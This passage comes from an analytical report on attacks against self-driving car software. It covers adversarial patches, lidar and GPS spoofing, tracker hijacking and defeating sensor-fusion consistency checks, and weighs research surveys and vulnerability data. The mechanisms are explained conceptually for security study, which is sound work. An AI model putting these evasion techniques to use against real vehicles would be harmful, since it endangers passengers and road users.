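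This makes jamming the connection much less useful to an attacker, but a car that keeps driving without a connection also can't receive a genuine order to stop, for example after the company has discovered a dangerous fault. A time limit on driving offline is a reasonable compromise, and it should vary a little from car to car so that a long outage doesn't make the whole fleet try to park at once. Passengers also need a control that works without the server. Waymo and Tesla both offer a command to pull over, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, and Tesla's Cybercab also has a physical stop button.

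## When a fooled component endangers the whole car

A false detection, a spoofed position or a forged message endangers people only if it changes how the car moves. Researchers therefore distinguish two levels of effect. A component-level effect is an error in one module's output, such as a detector missing a STOP sign in 90% of frames. A system-level effect is a change in how the whole car drives, such as running the sign.

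A team can measure a component-level effect by running the detector on recorded images. To measure a system-level effect, they need the complete driving system in a real or simulated car, because the car's movement determines what its sensors measure next. Few teams had done this by the end of 2021. Shen and colleagues found some form of system-level test for 16 of the 63 attacks and defences in their survey (25.4%), and for only 7.4% of the work on camera object detection. In surveys of attacks on drones and on speech recognition, the shares were 100% and 94% respectively. Cost explains part of the difference, since a self-driving test car costs about $250,000. Most of the teams that did test whole systems used simulators.

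### How a car absorbs errors

**Tracking** hides short gaps in detection. Say the tracker deletes an object only after L missed frames in a row, and an attack hides the object in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames. The chance that the attack gets through one stretch of L frames is then

P = p^L

With L at 60, or two seconds of video at 30 frames a second, an attack that works in 98% of frames removes the object about 30% of the time, and one that works in 90% of frames removes it about 0.2% of the time. Over a longer approach of 100 frames, the attacker has more chances, and the figures rise to about 54% and 0.9%.

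The 60-frame limit is only an example, but the result fits a 2020 estimate by Jia, Lu and colleagues. As Shen and colleagues report it, an attack on camera detection alone could succeed in up to 98% of frames and still not affect tracking.

Real misses are not independent, however, because a patch that fails at one distance probably fails in the neighbouring frames too. An attack that hides a sign in the first 90 frames of an approach and fails in the last ten also has a 90% success rate, and it deletes the track with certainty. A reader therefore can't tell from the average over frames whether an attack will delete the track.

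A car has more time to recover from a missed detection when the obstacle is farther away. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared stops in about 28 metres. If the detector misses a stationary van between 80 and 40 metres away and then finds it, the car can still stop in time. If it misses the van between 40 and 10 metres away, the car will crash unless it can brake much harder.

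A car's controller limits the effect of brief errors. At 15 metres per second, a car that points one degree off course for a twentieth of a second drifts by about 1.3 centimetres, and the controller can correct it at the next frame. If the error lasts two seconds, the drift is about half a metre. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues cite a study in which attacks that fooled a model failed against the whole vehicle, largely because the attack designs ignored factors such as steering rates, acceleration limits and sensor positions.

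Ordinary engineering choices can also block an attack. Researchers have fooled a neural predictor that Apollo uses, but a 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues notes that Apollo relies on it only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, Apollo bases its forecast mostly on the lanes. It also smooths the paths of tracked objects and may make no forecast for one that hardly moves. One published attack, which works on a chain of research models, places objects around a parked car so that the victim's software predicts the car will pull out. The attack would probably fail against Apollo, which would not predict the parked car's motion.

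### STOP signs in simulation

Shen and colleagues built a test platform called PASS to measure system-level effects, and used it to test attacks that hide a STOP sign. At the time, no study had tested these attacks on a whole driving system.

Researchers reproduced three published attacks, ShapeShifter, RP2 and SIB, in an industrial driving simulator. The simulated car approached a stop sign at a junction at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, in three kinds of light and three kinds of weather, for 45 combinations. Its software detected and tracked the sign, planned a stop and controlled the car. The tracker needed four detections to create a track and deleted it after 40 consecutive frames (two seconds) without a detection.

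| Attack | Result on the detector | Result on the car |
|---|---|---|
| ShapeShifter | Hid the sign in over 90% of frames within 10 metres | Ran the sign at 10 mph only |
| RP2 | Hid the sign in every one of its best 50 frames in a row at 10 mph | Always stopped |
| SIB | Same as RP2 at 10 mph | Always stopped |

The car usually stopped because it had already detected the sign from further away and its tracker retained that detection. Speed matters because a slow car's camera captures more frames near the sign, where the attack works best. In two seconds, a car at 10 mph covers about 9 metres, which fits within ShapeShifter's strongest range. At 15 mph, it covers more than 13 metres.

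The result for RP2 and SIB at 10 mph looks odd at first, because both hid the sign for 50 frames in a row, which should have deleted the track. Most likely, this happened too late, when the car had already braked or stopped. If so, even a measure designed to reward long runs of success can mislead, because it doesn't account for where the car is during the run.

At 10 mph, ShapeShifter made the car run the stop sign every time with two of the three software versions. With the third, the car stopped. That version appears to be the one that also read the sign's position from an HD map, which a patch can't alter.

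PASS also has limits. Shen and colleagues could not reproduce SIB from its paper, so they generated missed detections at random, at the rates its inventors had reported. If they drew each frame separately, the simulation would produce fewer long runs of misses than a real patch might. They also compared the simulator with 20 real drives past a ShapeShifter sign, and the detector's confidence rose and fell similarly in both, with an average correlation of 0.75. This suggests that the simulated camera images are realistic, but the real drives used a phone on the windscreen and did not test whether a car would stop.

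The results agree with the later tests on production cars, where hiding attacks mostly failed and some cars kept signs in memory for much longer than two seconds. The two-second retention time is also a design choice, since dropping objects sooner would make the tracker easier to attack and never dropping them would leave the car braking for objects that are no longer there.

### Tracing an error to the brakes

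Testing every attack on a whole car is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues look for the point at which an error would stop spreading. Their error-propagation graph follows an attack from module to module and sets a condition that the error must meet at each step. The conditions cover the error's size, persistence and distance from the car, as well as the attacker's precision.

These rules decide most cases:

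- A false track requires an error that persists over several frames, even if it misses some of them.
- A false forecast requires an error in every frame, but tracking can fill the gaps.
- The error must change over time to affect either tracking or prediction.
- Prediction can turn an error at a middling distance into a conflict close to the car.
- Hard braking or a collision requires an error, or a predicted one, close to a moving car.

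In the lidar case from the start of this report, a ghost vehicle directly in front of the car fails the distance rule, because spoofers can rarely place one that close.

The ghost could instead be 15 metres ahead in the next lane, travelling at 6 metres per second while the car travels at 10. The attacker moves it sideways by 10 centimetres in each frame, ten times a second. The tracker calculates a sideways speed of one metre per second, and the prediction module expects the ghost to move three metres sideways into the car's lane in three seconds. By then the gap will have shrunk to three metres, so the planner brakes now, even though the attacker has not placed any of the ghost's points near the car.

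The attack is still difficult. When Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues spoofed the VLP-16, the easiest lidar in their tests, the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans, more than three times the sideways step in this example. A tracker would smooth out part of the noise, but it might take longer to settle on a direction, or never settle on one.

Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that, for many attacks, causing an error is easier than controlling and sustaining it. Weather, light and unknown details of the victim's sensors make an error less precise. In one study of trajectory prediction, keeping a forecast wrong over six frames was much harder than making it wrong in one. Close objects are hard to fake or hide because they return more lidar points and fill more of the camera image.

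An attack that hides an obstacle in its path from the car leads directly to a collision, but one that slows a detector or makes the car misread a sign does harm only if the traffic situation at that moment makes the error dangerous. For attacks of the second kind, a success rate measured in a few chosen scenes is weak evidence of how often an attacker would find such a situation on the road.

Zhang and colleagues asked 15 security researchers to each review the graph for a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six points, but only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs represent uncertainty. The method is therefore better at finding where a route is blocked than at estimating how often an open route would succeed.

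### When later modules make an error worse

The tracker's memory protects the car against a few missed frames, but it can also preserve a false track. Jia and colleagues, who made the 98% estimate, exploited this in an attack called tracker hijacking. For a few frames, a patch shifts the detector's box to one side instead of hiding the object. The tracker then attaches the object to the wrong path and keeps following that path for a while after the attack ends. According to Shen and colleagues, such attacks can make the car perceive a parked vehicle as being in the driving lane, or the vehicle ahead as being outside it.

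Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in object tracking. Apollo and Autoware both use an object's class to help match new detections with existing tracks. In an experiment on recorded drives, the team changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker they used discarded the car's history and started a new track for the motorcycle. The new track was too short for the prediction module, so it made no forecast for the vehicle, even though the detector had located it correctly throughout.

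Errors in the car's estimate of its position spread even further, because the software uses that estimate to place everything else on the road. When Zhang and colleagues shifted the estimate by less than a metre, all the surrounding vehicles appeared displaced. In one scene, the prediction module then forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car.

In both experiments, the team edited the data rather than attacking a sensor. The results show that small errors can grow inside the software, but not whether an attacker could produce exactly those errors from the roadside.

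### Sensor fusion as a defence

Fusion protects a car against an attack on one sensor because the others still measure the scene correctly. How well it does so depends on the rule for settling disagreements. Take a camera that an attacker fools in 90% of frames, and a lidar that the attacker can't touch. The lidar detects a real object 95% of the time and reports a ghost in the chosen place 1% of the time. If the camera works perfectly whenever the attack fails, two simple rules give these success rates for the attacker:

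| The car accepts an object if | Hiding a real object | Adding a ghost |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor detects it | 4.5% | 90.1% |
| Both sensors detect it | 90.5% | 0.9% |

Each rule stops one kind of attack and lets the other through. Real systems weight each sensor by its reliability for the given object, distance and weather, which reduces this trade-off but doesn't remove it. A designer who fears collisions more than needless braking will favour the first rule and accept more ghost objects.

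Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization against a system with sensor fusion. For the other 55, the graph includes a condition that nobody had checked, such as "LiDAR dominates sensor fusion". This gap is serious for robotaxis with several kinds of sensor but matters less for cars that rely on cameras.

Defenders have made the same omission. Khan and colleagues found that 16 of 48 studies propose a defence based on several sensors, often without evidence that it would stop the attack in question. Liu and Park did test their defence, which compares lidar detections with those from a stereo camera (a sensor that estimates depth from two images). It still detected the attack when they targeted both sensors at once. But according to Shen and colleagues, it processed data more slowly than the sensors delivered it, so a moving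 car could not have relied on it.

### Attacks designed to survive fusion

Only 7 of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed involve attacks on systems with sensor fusion. Some of these attacks fool several sensors at once, while others target a single sensor and exploit the way the car combines the data.

**One object for two sensors.** In 2021, Cao, Wang and colleagues designed objects, such as a traffic cone, that both camera and lidar detectors miss. An object's shape determines where laser pulses land and how light and shade fall on its surface in the camera image, so a program can adjust one shape until both detectors fail. The attacker doesn't have to synchronise two attacks, because one object affects both sensors. Other researchers have since used objects with reflective material to fool radar as well.

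Unlike most work on detection, this study also simulated the rest of the driving system. The attack mainly threatens a car that hits the object, so somebody has to leave something heavy or hard enough to do damage in the road.

**False lidar points that match the camera image.** Hallyburton and colleagues spoof only the lidar, placing the false points in line with a real vehicle that the camera already detects. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly. Each box in its image corresponds to a long, widening region of space called a frustum, and a false vehicle anywhere in that region would project to roughly the same part of the image.

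Many fusion programs match a lidar detection with a camera detection if their boxes in the image overlap enough. Overlap is usually measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a real car is 40 metres ahead and the ghost is the same size at 30 metres, the smaller box covers about 56% of the larger one. A program that requires 50% would accept the match, and the car would treat the vehicle as ten metres closer than it is.

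The camera detection thus appears to support a distance that the camera did not measure. According to Zhang and colleagues, the attack makes the lidar data dominate the fused result. Radar measures distance directly, so it should reveal the mismatch if the fusion software gives it enough weight. The attacker still has to inject the lidar points, which is much harder on lidars with random pulse timing.

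**GPS spoofing at a weak moment.** Driverless cars usually combine satellite positioning with lidar and motion sensors in a Kalman filter, the method that the RoboTack malware exploited in object tracking. In one dimension, the filter moves its estimate towards each new measurement by the fraction

K = P / (P + R)

where P is the filter's uncertainty about its own estimate and R is the uncertainty of the GPS measurement, both as variances (squared standard deviations). With a standard deviation of 10 centimetres for the estimate and 30 for GPS, K is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09), or 0.1. A false GPS position one metre to the left would then move the estimate by only 10 centimetres. Many filters would ignore it altogether, because they reject measurements more than about three standard deviations from what they expect, which here is 95 centimetres.

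Where the lidar finds little to match with its map, the filter's uncertainty might grow to 60 centimetres. K then rises to 0.8 and the rejection limit to two metres, so the filter accepts the same false position and moves its estimate by 80 centimetres. That is enough to put a 1.9-metre-wide car on the edge line of a 3.5-metre lane.

Shen, first author of the 2022 survey, led a 2020 study that used such moments to push cars off the road despite fusion. The numbers above are only illustrative, but Zhang and colleagues describe the same mechanism, in which the attacker spoofs GPS when it can override more reliable sensors, and the errors start small and grow. They consider continuous spoofing the main difficulty, since the attacker must keep a false signal on a moving car until a weak moment comes. Filters that check GPS more strictly when the lidar match is poor would make the attack harder,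 but that is also when the car most needs GPS.

**Infrared light and lidar together.** Khan and colleagues propose to create a pedestrian who isn't there by projecting an infrared pattern for the camera and injecting matching points into the lidar data. The pattern and the points must match in position, and in time to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h moves about 70 centimetres in 50 milliseconds.

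They tested the idea on recorded data without any lasers. They pasted pictures of real pedestrians into camera images and inserted point clusters as dense as those from real pedestrians at the same positions in the lidar scans. They report that such coordinated inputs can create convincing phantoms for a detector that merges camera and lidar data early. But a detector has no basis for rejecting a photograph of a pedestrian paired with a matching point cloud, so the test shows little more than that fusion can't detect perfectly forged inputs.

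That forgery is hard to produce on the road. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that car cameras filter out most light above about 700 nanometres, that a strong laser can saturate the image, and that real spoofers can't place points perfectly. An infrared pattern would also have to look like a person to the detector, which is much harder than pasting in a picture of one.

An attacker could also delay one sensor's data so that it no longer matches another's in time. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a one-second delay in the lidar data made a popular fusion model miss a vehicle only ten metres ahead. Published attacks that slow down a detector have sometimes caused delays of more than eight seconds. Software that compares timestamps should detect a gap this large, but the car would then have to discard the late data and drive with one sensor fewer.

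### How far each kind of attack has to travel

The number of modules between the attacker's first change and the steering varies widely, even within one kind of attack.

| Attack | Kind | Where the driving software first goes wrong | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch that hides a STOP sign | Physical-world | Camera detection | Fusion or map, tracking, planning |
| Object shaped to fool camera and lidar | Physical-world | Camera and lidar detection | Other sensors, tracking, planning |
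| Car driven to mislead prediction | Physical-world | Prediction | Planning |
| Boxes placed beside the road | Physical-world | Planning | Nothing before control |
| Ghost vehicle from lidar spoofing | Sensor | Lidar detection | Fusion, tracking, prediction, planning |
| False satellite position | Sensor | Localization | Fusion, planning |
| Altered camera feed | Cyber | Camera detection | Fusion, tracking, planning |
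| False object list from a compromised module | Cyber | Prediction or planning | Planning |
| Forged message on the CAN bus | Cyber | Brakes or steering | Limits in the control units |

Most physical-world attacks target perception, so nearly all of the driving system runs after the error and can absorb it. The boxes are an exception because they cause the first error in the planner, which leaves fewer later stages to correct it.

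Sensor attacks on lidar, radar and cameras begin one step before perception and must get through the same modules as a patch. Attacks on positioning have a shorter path because the planner uses the car's position directly, with no tracker to check whether an object has really moved. Once a false position gets through localization, the car steers by it.

A cyber attacker can choose the entry point, within the limits of their access. Shen and colleagues note that a compromised ROS node can send data straight to prediction or planning. The node can do this in every frame. In the calculation for the 60-frame tracker, a patch that works in 98% of frames succeeds in about three stretches out of ten, while a program that deletes the object from every message always succeeds. An attacker who controls the right module therefore has the precision and persistence that roadside attackers struggle to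 achieve.

This advantage depends on where the attacker gets in. RoboTack edits the video from one camera, so its false data still has to get through detection, tracking and fusion, as a patch would. But the Jeep researchers sent messages directly to the brakes and steering, with no perception or planning software in between, although limits on speed and gear still restricted what they could do.

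## Why most research is on physical-world and sensor attacks

An attacker who controls the right program in a self-driving car can produce the error they want in every frame. Roadside attackers struggle to do that, yet researchers have published far more about roadside attacks. In the 2022 survey by Shen and colleagues, 63.0% of the attacks on driving AI were physical-world, 27.8% were sensor and 11.1% were cyber-layer.

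### What the 2022 survey counted

Shen and colleagues went through the full paper lists of leading conferences in security, computer vision, machine learning, AI and robotics from 2017 to 2021, and added a few well-known papers from elsewhere. Of the resulting 53 papers, 48 presented new attacks and eight presented defences, including three that did both.

The survey covers only papers on semantic AI security, its term for attacks on AI that could affect a car on the road. It excludes papers that edited the pixels of a digital image without explaining how an attacker could carry out the attack on a car, and work on AI that driving systems don't use, such as general image classifiers.

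The focus on AI also excluded most ordinary car hacking. The Jeep researchers sent messages directly to the brakes and steering, so their attack would not have qualified even if the Jeep had been driving itself. Shen and colleagues mention other surveys that cover in-vehicle networks and sensor hardware.

The percentages are shares of attacks, not papers. A paper that attacks several parts of a driving system counts once for each part, so the 48 attack papers yield 54 attacks. The shares correspond to 34 physical-world, 15 sensor and 6 cyber-layer attacks. These add up to 55, so at least one attack has two labels.

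The six cyber-layer attacks come from only four of the 48 papers (8.3%), and three of the six come from *AVGuardian*, the study of compromised driving modules. The numbers are so small that one more paper with three cyber-layer attacks would have raised the cyber-layer share of attacks from 11.1% to 15.8%.

About 85% of the surveyed papers appeared after 2019, so the percentages mostly reflect research from 2020 and 2021. One of the four cyber-layer papers was published in 2018 and the other three in 2020. None was published in 2021, although the field as a whole was growing fast.

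One technique also accounts for much of the imbalance. Half of all the attacks change an object's texture, usually with a computed pattern. Without them, the cyber layer would have 6 of the remaining 27 or so attacks (22%). It would still be the smallest group, but the physical-world group would have only about seven.

### The missing newer count

No later survey has repeated the three-way count. Zhang and colleagues selected 121 papers from 2015 to 2025, more than twice as many as the 2022 survey, but they covered sensor attacks in the broad sense and excluded network attacks on connected vehicles.

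Khan and colleagues started with 124 candidate papers and kept 48, all published between 2019 and 2025. The search terms they list include "LiDAR spoofing", "camera spoofing" and "sensor security", but nothing about malware, middleware or in-vehicle networks. A search like this will find few cyber-layer papers, however many exist.

The survey of vehicle vision systems by Gupta and Passerone looks more balanced. It describes eight attack vectors, including data poisoning, model theft, side channels and interception of data in transit. Most of these belong to the cyber layer. But the list doesn't show how many papers study each vector, and that number may vary widely.

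The 11.1% figure therefore describes research up to about 2021. Researchers have since published backdoor attacks on models that change structure as the car drives, attacks through data shared between cars, and searches for flaws in Autoware. Physical-world and sensor research has also grown, so the current share could be higher or lower.

### Drones and speech recognition

Shen and colleagues compared their result with earlier surveys of two related fields. Cyber-layer attacks made up 53.8% of attacks on drones and 52.9% of attacks on systems that recognise speech or identify speakers, both almost five times the share for driving AI.

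Shen and colleagues don't state how many drone attacks the 53.8% covers. They use 19 drone attacks in another comparison, but no whole number out of 19 gives 53.8%, though 7 of 13 and 14 of 26 both do. They also give one share of the 19 as "88.9% (8/19)", although 8 of 19 is 42.1%. A small sample or an error like this would not close such a wide gap, but the figures are less precise than their decimals suggest.

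The three surveys also differ in what they count as an attack. The speech figure includes attacks that use audio files. An attacker who uploads an altered recording to a speech service is using the service's normal input, and the closest equivalent for a car is digitally editing the camera image. Shen and colleagues excluded studies of such attacks on cars unless they explained how the attacker would edit the image. This rule is sensible because people don't upload images to robotaxis, but it lowers the cyber-layer share for cars, while the speech figure has no comparable reduction.

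Drones have a more obvious weak point than self-driving cars. A pilot on the ground usually controls a drone by radio and watches its video over another radio link, and attackers can target both. A self-driving car has no pilot whose commands an attacker could replace, although some fleets have remote operators. This may partly explain why the two research fields differ.

### Possible reasons for the imbalance

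Researchers already knew how to fool an image classifier by changing pixels, and printed patches were a small extension of that work. Shen and colleagues think this is probably why texture attacks are so common.

How researchers share code supports this explanation. More than half of the papers from computer vision and machine learning conferences had public code, so the next team could start from a working attack. Only 7 of 34 papers from security conferences did. Among papers on sensor attacks, 1 of 12 did, partly because a laser rig is harder to share than a program. When one team published the circuit diagrams and parts list for its lidar spoofer, another group built on the design.

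However, backdoors also come from general machine learning research and require no special hardware to study, yet the survey contains only one backdoor paper. Familiarity with the method therefore helps explain why there are so many patch attacks, but it doesn't explain well why there are so few cyber-layer attacks.

Anyone can put a sticker on a road sign without access to the car, but changing the car's data requires breaking into a computer first. Researchers may reasonably want to study the attack that more people could carry out.

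Yet two thirds of the attacks in the survey assume complete knowledge of the driving system, which outsiders can't easily get for a commercial fleet. Someone who can copy a company's model can't necessarily change the version in its cars, but they have far more access than a passer-by with a sticker. Sensor attacks don't fit the explanation well either. A lidar attack at road speed took a tracking device and thousands of dollars' worth of equipment, and researchers still published more than twice as many sensor attacks as cyber-layer ones.

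Shen and colleagues note that developers generally want self-driving cars to drive using only their onboard sensors. Cars therefore have fewer network links that matter for driving than drones do, so researchers have less to attack over the network.

Shen and colleagues themselves point to two exceptions, map updates and the remote operator's link. When a Waymo car finds roadworks, for example, it shares the change with the operations centre and the rest of the fleet in real time. Their 2022 survey covered no attack on either link. The explanation has since weakened, because driverless fleets have grown and all the cars in a fleet depend on the same servers, updates and staff. The Wuhan stoppage showed that about a hundred cars can fail together, whatever the cause.

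**Software flaws in self-driving cars look much like flaws in other software.** Shen and colleagues call only one of the four cyber-layer papers, *AVGuardian*, relatively specific to self-driving cars. A memory error in a sensor driver resembles one in a printer driver, so finding it teaches a researcher little about driving AI, and a paper about it may not interest an AI conference.

Cyber-layer work can be published, as all four papers were, and Shen and colleagues don't claim otherwise. A better argument is that it is published elsewhere. Basu and Staron (2025), in *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, describe a study by Garcia and colleagues that traced the causes of bugs in Apollo and Autoware. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) examines how malicious open-source packages or badly configured build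 systems could lead to unsafe driving. Both studies concern the software of self-driving cars, but neither fits a survey of attacks on AI models.

Companies also have a reason to keep software flaws private until they fix them. A researcher may report a flaw, see it fixed within hours and never write a paper. There is no quick fix for an adversarial patch that fools a whole family of detectors, so researchers are more likely to publish that work.

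**Commercial systems are closed, and test cars are expensive.** A researcher can buy a Jeep or a Volkswagen and take it apart, but Waymo doesn't sell its cars, which helps explain why there is so little published work on hacking robotaxis. Closed systems hinder cyber research more than research on adversarial patches, because a patch computed on a public model may fool a private one, whereas an exploit usually works only on the software it was written for.

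Cost is a weaker explanation, because hardly any of the attacks needed a test car. About 90% of the work in the survey measured effects on a single component, often with recorded images. Cyber-layer research is also cheap, because Apollo and Autoware are free and run in a simulator. If money were the main obstacle, there should be more papers on malware than on laser attacks.

**The survey's own scope.** Shen and colleagues set out to study the security of driving AI, so attacks that bypass the AI could not appear in their count. Suppose that x cyber-layer attacks on cars lie outside the survey. To reach the share found for drones,

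(6 + x) / (54 + x) = 0.538

which gives x ≈ 50. That isn't an implausible number for a field that has surveys of its own. Gupta and Passerone list one from 2021 on attacks against in-vehicle networks and communication between vehicles. But the calculation is generous, because a wider scope would also let in more physical attacks, such as those on keyless entry.

The scope only partly explains the shortage of papers on cyber-layer attacks, because they were scarce even within it. A paper on malware that corrupts a car's object list would have qualified, but the team searched every paper list from five years of the leading conferences and found only four papers on cyber-layer attacks of any kind against driving AI.

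Of these explanations, scope and the spread of papers across fields seem to matter most for the low number of cyber-layer papers, and the head start of research on adversarial examples best explains the high number of physical-world papers. The evidence is indirect, however, since nobody has asked researchers why they chose their topics.

### What vulnerability databases show

Records of software flaws show almost the opposite. The US National Vulnerability Database lists publicly reported flaws in software and hardware, each with a description and a severity score from 0 to 10. Basu and Staron searched it for car-related entries from 2018 to September 2024, using brand names and terms such as "Autoware". After refining the search to tell "Audi" from "audio" and removing false matches by hand, they had 1,663 flaws.

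They then assigned each flaw to the part of the car's software or surrounding services where it arose. The table groups their yearly counts into two periods. The rows add up to 1,660, three fewer than the total they reported.

| Where the flaw arose | 2018–2021 | 2022–September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and embedded software | 903 (79.9%) | 118 (22.3%) |
| External apps and services | 64 (5.7%) | 168 (31.7%) |
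| Manufacturers' and suppliers' own tools | 58 (5.1%) | 97 (18.3%) |
| Telematics (the car's data connection) | 51 (4.5%) | 64 (12.1%) |
| Electronic control units | 18 (1.6%) | 41 (7.7%) |
| Entertainment system | 16 (1.4%) | 20 (3.8%) |
| Communication links such as Bluetooth | 10 (0.9%) | 13 (2.5%) |
| Sensors | 10 (0.9%) | 9 (1.7%) |

The external share rose partly because reports about chips fell sharply. If reports about apps and services had stayed at their earlier rate of 16 a year, their share would still have nearly doubled, to about 11%. But their number also rose, to about 61 a year.

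The fall in chip flaws is harder to interpret. Basu and Staron attribute a peak in 2019 to the many flaws reported in Qualcomm's chips. Their search finds a chip flaw only if the entry mentions cars, so a change in how one large chip maker words its reports could cause part of the drop. Researchers still study chip flaws. In *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software*, Basu analyses 180 flaws in automotive chip software and traces them to 16 root causes.

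Basu, Staron and three colleagues examined a smaller set of 413 flaws in a study published in the *Software Quality Journal* in September 2026, according to Market Business News' *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*. Centrum.cz's *Moderní auta mají nebezpečné slabiny. Hackeři mohou ovládnout vaše brzdy* reports that external applications accounted for the largest share, 36.2%, and software embedded in the vehicle for 23.5%. The external share had nearly tripled from an earlier period, according to the university's announcement.

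The rise is measured against a study of flaws from 2010 to 2019 and could have come from a difference in how the flaws were sorted. To check, the team applied the older study's method to the new records and still found an increase, according to TRT Haber's *Arabanızın en büyük güvenlik zafiyeti beklenmedik bir yerde olabilir*.

The exact figures are less certain. Press reports give the period as January 2022 to September 2024, for which the 2025 table lists 530 flaws, but its columns for 2022 and 2023 alone total exactly 413. The journal study may have left out the 2024 records or used a stricter filter. The external share in the 2025 table is about 32% with or without 2024, so the choice of records and categories seems to shift the result by several percentage points.

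Reports differ on whether vulnerabilities in cars are becoming more severe. Centrum.cz reports that the share of critical flaws rose from 5% in 2019 to 16% in 2023. OODA Loop's *Car Cybersecurity Study Shows Drop in Critical Vulnerabilities Over Past Decade* (2023) describes another dataset in which the critical share fell from 25% in 2016 to 12% in 2022. Basu and Staron found that the average severity score was highest in 2019, at 8.08, and lowest in 2024, at 7.19. Their scores also became more spread out, so the critical share could have risen even as the average fell. These figures don't clearly show whether cars are becoming more or less secure.

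A reported flaw has not necessarily been used in an attack. Sözcü's *Sürücülerin her gün farkında olmadan kullandığı özellik* reports that only 17 automotive flaws from the period studied appear in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Most of the study's 413 flaws did not appear in any of the exploitation sources its team checked. The study also did not demonstrate a takeover of a car's driving functions.

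The database and the 2022 survey each leave out most of what the other contains. A database entry normally describes a flaw in a named product that its maker can repair. A sticker that fools many detectors rarely fits that form, because the weakness comes from how such models learn. The 19 sensor flaws in the table are software faults in sensor products, not spoofing attacks. The table also has no row for perception, prediction or planning software. It shows that researchers find many software flaws in and around cars, but it shows almost nothing about how many of them affect self-driving cars.

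### Where cyber-layer research is scarce

There is plenty of research on hacking cars. It goes back at least to the CAN bus experiments of 2010 and includes attacks on real vehicles through phone networks, Bluetooth and carmakers' servers.

Few papers study attacks that use access to software to make the driving AI go wrong. The 2022 survey includes four cyber-layer papers, but only three describe such attacks. The fourth infers the car's route without affecting how it drives. More studies of such attacks have followed, but many test a model, a simulator or a small robot rather than a full-size car.

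Studies of attacks on the communication links that set driverless fleets apart are rarer still, and the closest experiments used other systems, such as a surgical robot. Researchers without access to a fleet's servers can't easily run more realistic tests, and the companies that have access publish little about such tests.

Published work also rarely covers an attack from beginning to end. Car hackers have shown how to break in, mostly to vehicles that people drive, and their attacks usually end with unlocked doors or a few forged commands. Researchers who study driving AI mostly assume that the break-in has already happened. The paper counts and flaw databases don't measure how likely it is that someone could break into a robotaxi and then quietly corrupt its view of the road.

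## What the shortage of cyber-layer research means for defence

In 2022 Shen and colleagues found nine published defences for driving AI and 54 attacks on it, whereas drone research was divided almost evenly between the two. All nine defences protect software that processes camera or lidar data. None was designed to stop an attacker who is already inside the car's computers, so progress on such defences may do little against a break-in.

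### How the nine defences work

Six of the nine defences are consistency checks, which compare data with another source or with physical law and raise an alarm if the two disagree. One compares the lidar's detections with those of a stereo camera. Another checks whether laser pulses have passed through the space that a detected vehicle should fill, since a real car would block them. The remaining three defences make the model harder to fool, for example through adversarial training.

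None of the nine defences aims at prevention, which means removing a weakness rather than detecting attacks or making them less likely to succeed. A third of the drone defences do. Shen and colleagues suggested certified robustness as a way to prevent attacks, but the guarantees available in 2022 covered only small changes to a digital image, and the calculations might have been too slow for a moving car.

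Only three of the eight defence papers report a test against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and tries to get around it. All four defences in those papers held up. However, the attackers in these tests had no extra access. They still had to get past the check through the camera or lidar, and could not rewrite the messages it reads.

The count of nine also leaves out the protection for message fields that Hong and colleagues published together with their attacks on Apollo. Shen and colleagues list that paper only under attacks, because they counted only defences that address weaknesses in the AI itself. Their count is therefore fair for defences of AI models, but it understates the work on protecting the software around them.

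### Defence research since 2022

Defence papers may now outnumber attack papers, at least for cameras. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, reviewed research up to May 2025 and included 32 defence papers and 17 attack papers on autonomous systems from 2020 onwards. This count is not directly comparable with the 2022 one because it covers other robots as well as cars and includes papers that only benchmark or survey defences as defence papers.

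The range of methods has also grown. Zhang and colleagues sort the defences in their 2025 survey into seven classes, from random lidar timing to groups of cars that compare what their sensors detect. Defences in one class monitor the planner and controller while the car drives, to block or repair unsafe behaviour. Such a monitor could also help against an intruder, because it checks for dangerous paths whether a sticker or a malicious program caused them. Zhang and colleagues expect this class to catch large or lasting errors better than subtle ones.

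Testing has improved less. Curran and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers often present defences as "an afterthought" to an attack, and that most are hard to prove secure. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* proposed several defences but tested none of them, because the aim was to measure the attacks on an unprotected system first and the heavier defences needed more computing power than the small vehicles had.

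*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (October 2026) gives an example of a more demanding test. Attacks on Autoware and a defence against them adapted to each other over eight generations in a simulator. In 40 drives along an empty 60-metre route, the car arrived 18 times, ran out of time 16 times and had a collision 6 times. The study scores a timeout as a tie, but a robotaxi passenger might consider it a failure, and by that standard the attacks disrupted 55% of the drives. The experiment was a single run on one simple route, so the exact figures mean little. However, new attacks repeatedly defeated defences that had worked a generation earlier, which a test against a fixed attack can't reveal.

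### What a consistency check takes for granted

The argument that this research doesn't protect against intrusion has three premises:

1. Most defences for driving AI compare data with other data or with physical law.
2. A comparison can expose an attack only if the attacker can't falsify both sides of it or the program that makes it.
3. An attacker inside the car's software can do one or the other.

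Suppose a camera and a lidar each estimate the distance to the car ahead, as z₁ and z₂, and a check raises an alarm if

|z₁ − z₂| > τ

where τ is the largest difference that normal errors would explain. A roadside attacker who shifts the camera's estimate by an amount a changes the difference by a, and the check notices if a is large enough. An intruder who can write both messages adds a to each of them:

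|(z₁ + a) − (z₂ + a)| = |z₁ − z₂|

The difference stays the same however large *a* is. An intruder who controls the checking program doesn't need to do this, because they can suppress the alarm.

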